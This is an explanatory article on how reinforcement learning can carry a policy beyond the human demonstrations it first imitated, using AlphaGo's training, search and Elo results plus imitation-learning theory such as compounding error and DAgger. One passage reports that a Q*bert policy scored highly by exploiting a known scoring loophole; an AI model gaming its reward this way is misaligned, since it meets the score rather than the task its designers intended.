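# How reinforcement learning can take a policy beyond its demonstrator: AlphaGo, its successors and the risks of exploration

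## What is a demonstrator, and what would it mean to surpass one?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer program to make decisions. In imitation learning, the program learns to copy recorded decisions made by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own decisions, receives a score for how they turn out, and shifts towards those that score well. Engineers often use the two in sequence. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European champion at the board game Go by five games to nil, first copied human moves and then played against itself (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this order as standard practice in fields from robotics to language.

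A program that only copies its demonstrator copies the bad habits too. If it also learns from results, it may become better than the demonstrator, but "better" has several meanings, and evidence that a program is better in one sense is often poor evidence that it is better in another.

### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a Go program, the situation is the board position and the actions are the legal moves. A policy can always pick the same move in a given position or spread its probability over several moves.

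The demonstrator is the person, group or program whose recorded actions the learner copies. It need not be excellent, and Wagenmaker and colleagues allow for one that acts partly at random and performs below the best possible standard. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the demonstrator, which it calls the "expert", as one or more proficient agents taken together.

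Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training raises the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of the video game StarCraft II, compares this to training a language model, which learns to give high probability to the word that a human writer put next.

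A reward is a number that scores how things went. AlphaGo's was +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one, with nothing in between. A robot's might be 1 if it picks up the can and 0 if it does not. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a play of a game or a trip through a maze, to use Sutton and Barto's examples from *Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on the rewards it receives in its own episodes.

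RL fine-tuning is reinforcement learning that starts from an already trained policy, called the base policy, which here was trained by imitation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, describes the loop that the methods share: the policy acts, the system collects the resulting episodes, an update changes the policy based on the rewards, and the new policy acts again. In games, the episodes can come from self-play, in which the learner plays against current or earlier copies of itself. Training then needs no human opponent, and the opponents improve along with the learner.

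### Two objectives

Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here D is the set of records, s is a recorded situation and a is the action the demonstrator took in it. The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy for giving a recorded action a very low probability. A policy scores 0 for a recorded action it gave probability 1, −0.69 for one it gave 0.5, and −4.6 for one it gave 0.01.

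Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps in an episode.

The reward appears only in the second formula. A set of Go records may include who won each game, but plain cloning doesn't use this information, so a losing player's blunder counts as much as a winning player's best move. Cloning also averages over a fixed set of records, while reinforcement learning averages over episodes that the policy itself generates, so a change in the policy changes the data it learns from next. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo's switch from cloning to reinforcement learning as a move "towards the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

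The second objective can be used only where someone can score the result. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, contrast Go, which has an unambiguous score, with driving a car or tying a knot, where a person can easily demonstrate good behaviour but would struggle to write a formula for it.

### A choice between three moves

Suppose that a demonstrator often reaches a certain position and chooses between three moves there. Move A, the demonstrator's habit, gets probability 0.60 and goes on to win 50% of games. Move B gets 0.30 and wins 55%. Move C gets only 0.10 and wins 80%. The demonstrator therefore wins

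0.60 × 50% + 0.30 × 55% + 0.10 × 80% = 54.5%

of games from this position. Four policies that a learner might adopt compare as follows, with natural logarithms:

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average log-probability of the recorded moves | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.90 | 54.5% |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | minus infinity | 50% |
| Nearly always C | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | −4.15 | 79.45% |
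| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | minus infinity | 80% |

The perfect copy has the best possible score on the imitation objective. Every other policy scores lower by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero only when they are identical. Cloning therefore stops at 54.5%, and any further shift towards C lowers the imitation score. On the reward objective, the same policy is 25.5 percentage points below the best result available in the position.

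Always playing the demonstrator's most common move makes the copy more consistent but weaker in this example, because that move happens to be the worst of the three.

The copy's own games contain the information that the imitation objective leaves out. In 1,000 games from this position it plays C about 100 times and wins about 80 of them, against roughly 300 wins in 600 games with A and 165 in 300 with B. An update that follows results will shift probability towards C. (The example holds the opponent fixed. In self-play the opponent learns too, and once it finds a good answer to C the 80% will shrink.)

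All this depends on the clone sometimes playing C. Suppose the records hold only twenty visits to the position. The chance that none of them shows C is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. In that case, a clone that reproduces the observed frequencies gives C a probability of zero, so it never plays C and cannot learn what C is worth, however many games it plays. Fine-tuning can compare A with B and settle on B, but it stops at 55%. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct problems in which, given too few demonstrations, at least half of all clones lack an action they need even to match the demonstrator, and fine-tuning on a clone's own attempts cannot recover that action.

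Neural networks usually give every legal move some probability, so the chance of trying a move is never exactly zero. But a move with a probability of one in a million is tried about once in a million visits to the position, which for a robot is practically never. Coverage is the extent to which a policy gives good actions enough probability to be tried. Exploration is taking actions whose consequences the learner does not yet know. A bad experiment in Go loses a game, but in other settings it can do real harm.

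### Four meanings of "surpass"

The weakest claim is that the fine-tuned policy beats the imitation-trained policy it started from. This is easy to check by having the two play each other. AlphaGo's policy after reinforcement learning won more than 80% of its games against the imitation-trained one. But this result does not show that it surpassed the demonstrator, because a copy can be much worse than the person or program it imitates.

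A stronger claim is that the policy beats the average demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines this as the policy's expected reward exceeding the mean reward of the recorded demonstrations. The paper also sets a separate, harder test, which requires the policy's expected reward to exceed the reward of the highest-scoring demonstration.

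Their experiments show how far the tests can come apart. They cloned a demonstrator, then made the clone play progressively worse by mixing in random actions, and used the assumption that noisier play is worse play to learn a reward function. Finally they trained a policy on that learned reward by reinforcement learning. These are the true scores for four of their nine tasks, one a simulated running robot and three of them Atari video games:

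| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 | 94.7 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.75 | 22,543.8 |

On HalfCheetah, a policy that scored 100 would have beaten the clone by more than 200 points and still lost to the demonstrator. In Pong, the clone beat the average demonstration but not the best one, and reinforcement learning on the learned reward did worse on every comparison. The large gains elsewhere should be discounted somewhat, because the demonstrator was a program that Brown and colleagues had stopped training early, which made it easier to beat, and because the scores come from the best of three training runs.

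"The best" is ambiguous too, because the best demonstration may come from an ordinary player who got lucky. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a model with the best demonstrator. The model "transcends" its sources if its average reward is higher than that of every individual expert in the data. An exact copy of the group can never do this in the paper's setting, where each expert is equally likely to supply any given example, because the copy earns the experts' average reward, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

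The three moves show why it matters who produced the records. Frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10% could come from one player who varies, or from ten players, of whom six always play A, three always play B and one always plays C. The clone is the same in both cases, and so is the fine-tuned policy, which always plays C and wins 80%. If the records came from one player, the policy is 25.5 points better than its only demonstrator. If they came from ten, it beats their average by the same margin but only matches the player who always plays C. Without information about who made which move, we can't tell from the records which description is true.

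In neither case has the policy found anything new. The remaining meaning of "surpass" is to use actions that no demonstrator used, and testing for this requires a search of the records. A higher score is not evidence of novelty, because a policy can improve a great deal by playing a rare move more often or, as in *SpeedTuning* (2026), by running the same learned robot skill faster. A new move is also not necessarily an improvement, since demonstrators may have avoided it because it is bad. Searching the records is difficult because most positions in a long game are themselves new. Zhang and colleagues note that after about move 15 of a chess game the records are extremely unlikely to show what each expert would do. A claim of novelty then has to rest on an estimate of how likely the demonstrators were to choose the move, which is weaker evidence than a count. New answers do not always require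 reinforcement learning. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how a model trained purely by imitation can combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

Even with the meaning of "surpass" fixed, a single overall win rate can hide a loss. Suppose C wins 95% of its games against weak opponents, who make up three-quarters of the field, and 35% against strong ones, for an overall rate of 80%, while B wins 55% against everybody. Changing from B to C then raises the overall win rate by 25 points but lowers the win rate against strong opponents from 55% to 35%.

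AlphaGo is a real example. The policy that won more than 80% of games against the imitation-trained copy was less useful than that copy inside the complete program, which looked ahead through possible continuations before moving. Silver and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A program that looks ahead needs alternatives to consider. The head-to-head win rate did not reveal this loss of variety. In Q*bert, the policy scored some 26 times as much as the best demonstration by exploiting a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points, so its score is little evidence of skill at the game as its designers meant it to be played.

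### Why anyone starts from demonstrations

Imitation is a useful starting point even when reward is the real goal, because a learner with no idea what to do almost never earns a reward in a large problem, and without rewards it has nothing to learn from. In a task of twenty steps with ten options at each step, where only one sequence succeeds, random choices succeed once in 10 to the power of 20 attempts. A clone that picks the right option 80% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 87 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on.

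Go is much larger, with about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, according to the estimates Silver and colleagues use. But even random play produces a winner in every game, whereas a robot trying to tie a knot with random movements has no such guarantee of success. Osa and colleagues see the expert's role, where a reward is available, as reducing "tremendous and expensive global exploration", and they cite theoretical work in which an expert can reduce the number of attempts exponentially.

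Some systems keep using the demonstrations during fine-tuning. *VLingNav* (2026), a robot navigation model, trains on a weighted sum of the imitation and reinforcement learning objectives. According to the paper, reinforcement learning alone can be unstable and waste attempts when tasks are long and rewards are rare, while imitation alone may overfit to the situations the expert visited and fail in others that the robot gets into.

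## How did AlphaGo go from copying human moves to beating a professional?

To build AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues first trained a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, to imitate human moves. They then fine-tuned a copy of it through self-play, leaving the original trained only on human games. They used the fine-tuned network's games to train another network to judge positions. During play, a search combined these parts.

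| Part | What it learned from | Work in the finished program |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 28.4 million positions from human games | Proposes moves to the search |
| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games | Plays simulated games quickly to the end |
| RL network | 1.28 million games of self-play | None directly; its games train the value network |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play | Judges positions in the search |

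The network produced by reinforcement learning never chose a move in a match, so its effect on the result is harder to determine than it appears from the usual summary of AlphaGo. In that summary, the program copied humans, practised against itself and then beat them.

### Copying human moves

The demonstrators were people who played online on the KGS Go Server and held ranks there of 6 to 9 dan. Dan ranks grade strong players, and 9 dan is the top of the amateur scale, which is separate from the professional one. The 160,000 games supplied 29.4 million positions, each with the move that the human played next. Silver and colleagues kept one million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million, adding every rotation and reflection of each board because neither changes the game.

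The network receives a position as 48 grids. Each grid records one kind of fact about every point on the board, such as whose stone is there, how many moves ago it was played, or how many empty points its group touches. Two of the grids come from a short calculation about ladders, which are chases across the board that end in capture or escape, so the input contains a little Go knowledge beyond the position itself. The network's thirteen layers turn the grids into a probability for every legal move.

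Training at this stage was behavioural cloning. For a randomly chosen position s in which the human played a, the weights σ of the policy p_σ shift in proportion to

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

which makes the human's move slightly more probable in that position. This took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

The best network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another research group. Small differences in accuracy came with large differences in playing strength. Among three networks that differed only in size, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 55.9%. Playing without search against the middle-sized network, the smallest won 36% of its games and the largest won 67%.

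In its matches, AlphaGo used a faster version of the network, with an accuracy of 55.4%. The version with 57.0% accuracy averaged its answers over all eight orientations of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position instead of about 5. On its own, the slower version beat the faster one in 69% of games. Inside the complete program it won only 5%, because the search could evaluate far fewer positions in the time available.

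The team also wanted a policy that could play a whole game in a fraction of a second. They trained this rollout policy, a simple formula based on small local patterns of stones, on human games from another server, Tygem. It matches the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but it picks a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

### Playing for the result

Silver and colleagues then made a copy of the supervised network and trained it to win. In each round, the copy played 128 games against an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool. The current version joined the pool after every 500 rounds. Training ran for 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 GPUs.

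Varying the opponent helps in self-play because a network that plays only against its latest version may learn to beat that one opponent without getting better at Go.

If z_t stands for the final reward, +1 or −1, as seen by the player who moved at step t, the weights ρ of the RL network change according to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

The formula is the same as the cloning rule except for z_t, but the network now picks the move a_t itself by sampling from its own probabilities. After a win, the update makes each of the network's moves in that game more probable, just as cloning does with human moves, and after a loss it makes them less probable. On average, these updates raise the expected reward, a result that goes back to Ronald Williams's work in 1992.

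One game is very poor evidence about any particular move. Training makes a blunder more probable if the network wins anyway, and a brilliant move less probable if it loses. Only over a great many games do these errors average out and the moves that help to win become more probable.

The version of the rule that the team actually ran reduces this noise:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\partial \rho}\,\bigl(z_t^i - v(s_t^i)\bigr)$$

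Here n is the number of games in the batch, T_i is the length of game i, and α sets the size of the step. The new term v(s), called a baseline, estimates the expected result from position s. If a player has a 90% chance of winning, the expected result is 0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1. A win then counts for only 0.2, because it was likely, while a loss counts for −1.8. The team ran the whole training sequence twice. The baseline was zero on the first pass and came from the value network on the second, which the team reported gave a small boost.

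The reward does not depend on the margin. White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, so the narrowest possible win is by half a point, which earns the same +1 as a win by fifty. This partly explains the slack-looking moves that AlphaGo later played when it was ahead, some of which commentators took for mistakes. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same tendency in search-based Go programs generally, which have little incentive to extend a lead or reduce a deficit once the result looks settled.

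The RL network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which was ranked 2 dan on KGS. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move, while the RL network did not look ahead.

Silver and colleagues compare the 85% with an 11% win rate against Pachi for the previous state of the art, which relied on supervised learning alone. The 11% belongs to an earlier network, though Wu and colleagues mistakenly give it as the score of AlphaGo's own supervised network, from which the RL stage began. AlphaGo's supervised network won 55% of its games against Pachi in the AlphaGo team's tournament (95% confidence interval 47% to 62%). Pachi ran more simulations per move in that tournament (400,000) than in the games behind the 85%, so the 85% should be compared with a figure above 55%.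 Most of the rise from 11% to 85% therefore came from better imitation.

Evidence for the result also comes from outside DeepMind. Wu and colleagues at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan rebuilt the policy networks with slight changes, using KGS games and records of professional play. Their supervised network predicted 56% of moves in the KGS test games and 52% in the professional ones. After one round of reinforcement learning without a baseline, their RL network won 70% of its games against Pachi.

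### Learning to judge a position

A player who looks ahead has to stop somewhere and judge the position reached. The ideal judge would give the result under perfect play, which nobody can compute for Go. Silver and colleagues settled for the value function of their strongest policy, that is, the average result when the RL network plays both sides from that position on:

$$v^{p}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid s_t=s,\ a_{t\ldots T}\sim p\right]$$

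The value network estimates this number. It has nearly the same structure as the policy networks, but it outputs a single number between −1 and +1. Training reduces the squared difference between that output and the game's actual result.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the winner from positions in the human games, but it generalised poorly. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised the results of the games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and are all labelled with the same result, so the KGS records hold millions of positions but only 160,000 results.

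The solution was to take each training position from a different game, so the team generated more than 30 million games of self-play. For each game, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The supervised network played the first U − 1 moves, the program picked the next move at random from the legal ones, and the RL network then played both sides until the game ended. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set, together with the final result.

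In this procedure, the supervised network and the random move add variety. They lead to positions that the RL network would seldom reach on its own, including many that follow a bad move, and a search has to evaluate plenty of those. The result must depend on the RL network's play alone, or the label would not be a fair sample of the value that the team wanted to estimate. A senseless move does no harm in a simulated game, so the team could use 30 million of them.

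With the new data, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so it was hardly memorising any more. It was consistently more accurate than averaging games played out by the fast rollout policy. A single evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of play-outs by the RL network, with 15,000 times less computation. The RL network is too slow to play out games during a match, so the search uses the value network instead.

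### Choosing a move by search

During a match, AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running many simulations. Each simulation follows a short path down the tree and returns an evaluation. For every move a in every position s of the tree, the program stores three numbers: P(s,a), the probability that the supervised network gives to the move; N(s,a), the number of simulations that have gone through it; and Q(s,a), the average evaluation from those simulations.

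A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest sum of average verdict and bonus:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\bigl(Q(s_t,a)+u(s_t,a)\bigr),\qquad u(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Silver and colleagues set the constant c to 5. The bonus u favours moves that a human would probably play, and it shrinks as the program visits a move more often, so good results count for more as the search goes on. Because of the square root, a move's bonus grows slowly while the program visits other moves.

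When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree at a position s_L, the program judges that position in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and the rollout policy plays the game out to the end, with a result z_L of +1 or −1. The verdict is a weighted average:

$$V(s_L)=(1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L)+\lambda z_L$$

In the matches, λ was 0.5. AlphaGo then adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and includes the evaluation in each move's average. Once a move has been visited more than about 40 times, AlphaGo adds the resulting position to the tree, and the supervised network supplies probabilities for the moves available there. When the search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

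The choice between moves A, B and C in the last section can show what this does. On a scale from −1 to +1, their win rates of 50%, 55% and 80% become 0, 0.10 and 0.60. Suppose that 100 simulations have so far followed the demonstrator's frequencies:

| Move | P | Visits | Average verdict Q | Bonus u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
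| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

The next simulation goes to C. If the average evaluations stay the same, C will have about three-quarters of the visits after 1,000 simulations and more than 90% after 10,000, and AlphaGo will play it. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would play C one time in ten, but the search leads AlphaGo to play it almost always, without changing any network's weights.

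Search, like further training, can take a program beyond its demonstrator, and both depend on knowing who wins. The program plays each rollout to the end of the game and scores the result by the rules of Go.

The probabilities P come from the supervised network, which worked better in the search than the stronger RL network did. The value network, however, worked better when it was derived from the RL network's games than from the supervised network's.

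The combination made the search very selective. In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did in its match against Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

### What surpassed whom?

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts missing and several other Go programs, and rated them on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger program wins. A gap of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games, or roughly one dan rank on the Go server KGS.

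| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Pachi (2 dan on KGS) | 1,298 |
| Supervised network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone (6 dan on KGS) | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
| AlphaGo without rollouts | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo, complete, on one machine | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, complete, on many machines | 3,140 |

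The supervised network on its own was much weaker than the people it copied. The weakest of them were ranked 6 dan, as was the commercial program Crazy Stone on the KGS server. The network was rated 412 points below Crazy Stone and won 8% of its games against it. Although it predicted more than half of the experts' moves, it evidently still made many bad ones.

The RL network did not play in the tournament without search, so it has no rating, but its win rates allow a rough guess. Winning 80% of games against the supervised network corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put the RL network near 1,760. Winning 85% against Pachi corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, which would put it near 1,600. Both figures are below Crazy Stone's rating. If they are about right, the RL network would have won between 13% and 27% of its games against Crazy Stone, and lost most of its games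 to the human players whose moves it had first learned from.

This is an inference, not a result that Silver and colleagues report, and estimates from a single pairing are loose. Based on the ratings, the supervised network should beat Pachi 78% of the time, but it won only 55%. The same network won all of its games against Zen, which is rated 371 points higher, though the wide confidence interval (65% to 100%) means that they cannot have played many. The 80% figure was also reported as "more than 80%", which would raise the estimate. However, the Pachi that lost 85% of its games ran fewer simulations than the Pachi with the rating, which would lower it. If the estimate is too low by 170 points or more, the RL network is at least level with Crazy Stone, but the error would have to be much larger to put it among the best of the demonstrators.

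The evidence that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning shows that the policy beat the network it started from, but it doesn't show that the RL network, playing by itself, had surpassed the demonstrators.

With search added to the supervised network and the rollout policy, but no value network, AlphaGo reached a rating of 2,416. Every learned part of that version came from human games. It rated almost 900 points above the supervised network alone and nearly 500 above Crazy Stone. At 230 points per dan, its lead over Crazy Stone would make it about 8 dan, though the conversion is crude because Crazy Stone's KGS rank is the highest that any version of the program achieved. Imitation plus search may therefore have caught up with most of the demonstrators before self-play contributed anything.

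Adding the value network brought another 474 points, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without it. This took AlphaGo from the level of strong amateurs to about the level of Fan Hui. The value network had learned from the RL network's games, but the whole gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning, because a value network trained on the supervised network's games would presumably have brought part of it. Silver and colleagues report that such a network did worse but don't give the size of the difference, which is the figure needed to determine how much the RL stage added to the finished program.

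The ratings of the other incomplete versions suggest that imitation mattered most. Removing the value network lowered the rating by 474 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the supervised network lowered it by 813. Even the version without the supervised network used a simple pattern formula in its place, which also came from human games. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the week of the Lee Sedol match, credits AlphaGo's advance over earlier programs mainly to imitation. The ratings are compatible with that view but do not establish it. The three losses add up to 2,000 points, far more than the 1,373 that separate the complete program from the supervised network alone, so the parts evidently depend on one another and the credit cannot be divided in a unique way.

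Some of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. Running on one machine with 40 search threads, it had an Elo rating of 2,890. With a single thread, the rating fell to 2,203. Spreading the program over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs raised the rating to 3,140, and this version won 77% of its games against the one-machine version. The 250-point gain required no further learning and was about half of what the value network added.

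Even the one-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When Crazy Stone, another program, began with four handicap stones, in effect several free moves, AlphaGo still won 77% of the time.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship three years running. Between 5 and 9 October 2015, he played ten games against the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines. In the five formal games, each side had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. AlphaGo won all five, one by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. The five informal games allowed only the 30-second periods, and Fan Hui won two of them. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

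All ten games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui are better evidence of AlphaGo's strength than the 5–0 score that most accounts give, and Silver and colleagues used all ten to calculate the ratings. AlphaGo won eight of them, which agrees with the 79% predicted by its 232-point rating lead over Fan Hui. It was clearly stronger than this one professional, but not overwhelmingly so, and professional ranks go up to 9 dan.

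AlphaGo faced a much harder test against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Lee was a 9 dan with 18 world titles, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* placed him among the top three players in the world. AlphaGo won four games to one.

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was a stronger version than the one that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind (2017) rates them at about 3,700 and 3,100 points, so the newer version would win some 97% of games between the two. The tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed took place before those improvements. Its results may still describe the newer program fairly well, but how much each part contributed could have changed in the five months between the matches.

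The best-known move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Playing Black, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally next to a white stone. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee Sedol, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative.

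In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from AlphaGo's own model of human play, not from a count of game records, where the position would hardly occur twice. The supervised network correctly predicted the human's move in more than half of all positions, but a model that accurate can still be unreliable about probabilities this small, so 1 in 10,000 is best read as "very unlikely" rather than as a precise estimate.

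A pure copy that sampled from these probabilities would have played the move once in 10,000 visits to the position. In the search, a move with that probability and no visits yet gets a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, if the constant was still 5. The search would therefore have tried the move late, and would have kept returning to it only if the evaluations from the value network and the rollouts were good.

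Hassabis cites the move as an example of AlphaGo's ability to "go beyond mimicking human experts and find entirely new strategies". This seems fair for the program as a whole, but the move is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, because a search with only human-trained parts can also promote a move to which its policy gave a low probability, as it did with move C. To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of search, someone would have to run the search on the same position without the value network and see whether it still chose move 37.

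Humans could play such moves too. In the fourth game, three days later, Lee Sedol played move 78, which Google also estimated had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match.

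## How far can a learner get by imitation alone?

AlphaGo's supervised network predicted more than half of its demonstrators' moves but played far below their level. Imitation often produces a learner weaker than its demonstrators, and the main reason applies well beyond Go. Under the right conditions, however, a learner can surpass everyone it imitates without ever receiving a reward.

### How small errors add up

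Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of a car near the verge. The network steers slightly less well than the driver and sooner or later drifts towards the verge. With few examples to go by there, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the recordings. This is usually called compounding error.

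Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly it can be. Suppose that an episode has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits. If C is the expected total cost, then

$$C(\text{clone})\le C(\text{expert})+\varepsilon T^2$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.01 × 100² = 100. No policy can do worse than that in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing about a clone that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. If the extra cost grew linearly, as εT, it would be 1.

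The square arises because a longer episode gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to spoil. A clone that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and lose 37 steps on average. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the episode from 100 to 200 steps raises the average loss from 4.9 steps to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

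A clone can also lose all 100 steps with an average error rate of 1% on the expert's situations. This happens if it always gets the first step wrong and would get the other 99 right, but a wrong first step ruins the episode.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The recordings lack the situations that the learner gets itself into, and one remedy is to add those situations to the training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with the algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with an ordinary clone. The clone acts, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the original data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats. It finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

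In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions. Otherwise, a poor first policy may fill the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

For a large enough number of rounds, the guarantee becomes

$$C(\text{DAgger})\le C(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon' + \text{a constant}$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can always correct a mistake within five steps, u is 5, and with an error rate of 0.01 the middle term is 5 instead of 100. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the middle term can again grow with the square of T.

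The error rate ε′ also differs from ε because it measures how well the best available policy can match the expert across all the situations collected during training, which may be harder than matching the expert on demonstrations alone.

Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. The Mario expert was a near-optimal planning program, which can be queried far more often than a human expert. DAgger always treats the expert's action as the correct one, so it can bring the learner closer to the expert, but its objective doesn't reward doing better than the expert.

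### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound was long a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often too pessimistic. They study cloning with the log-probability objective, which is the usual one in practice, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{clone})\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

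Here J is the expected total reward, R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the episode does not appear in the bound. If a task ends in success (1) or failure (0), and the learner has a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, then with 95% confidence the clone's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's. This holds whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 100,000.

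This does not contradict the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. An error rate of 1% per step means a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. Maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions also maximises the probability of whole recorded episodes, and longer episodes contain more decisions to learn from. Under the right conditions, the error per step therefore falls as fast as the number of steps grows. The bound then holds even if the clone loses all remaining reward after its first departure.

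The result depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The total reward has a fixed range, however long the episode | With a reward at every step, the loss can grow linearly with length |
| The same weights choose the action at every step | The bound gains another factor of the length |
| The expert always does the same thing in the same situation | The loss shrinks with the square root of n, not with n |
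| The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly | Growth with length can return |

When the conditions fail together, with an unpredictable expert and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. The clone's shortfall did not increase with episode length, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. They also prove that when the weights are shared, consulting the expert during training does not in general reduce the number of episodes needed, even where mistakes are easy to correct.

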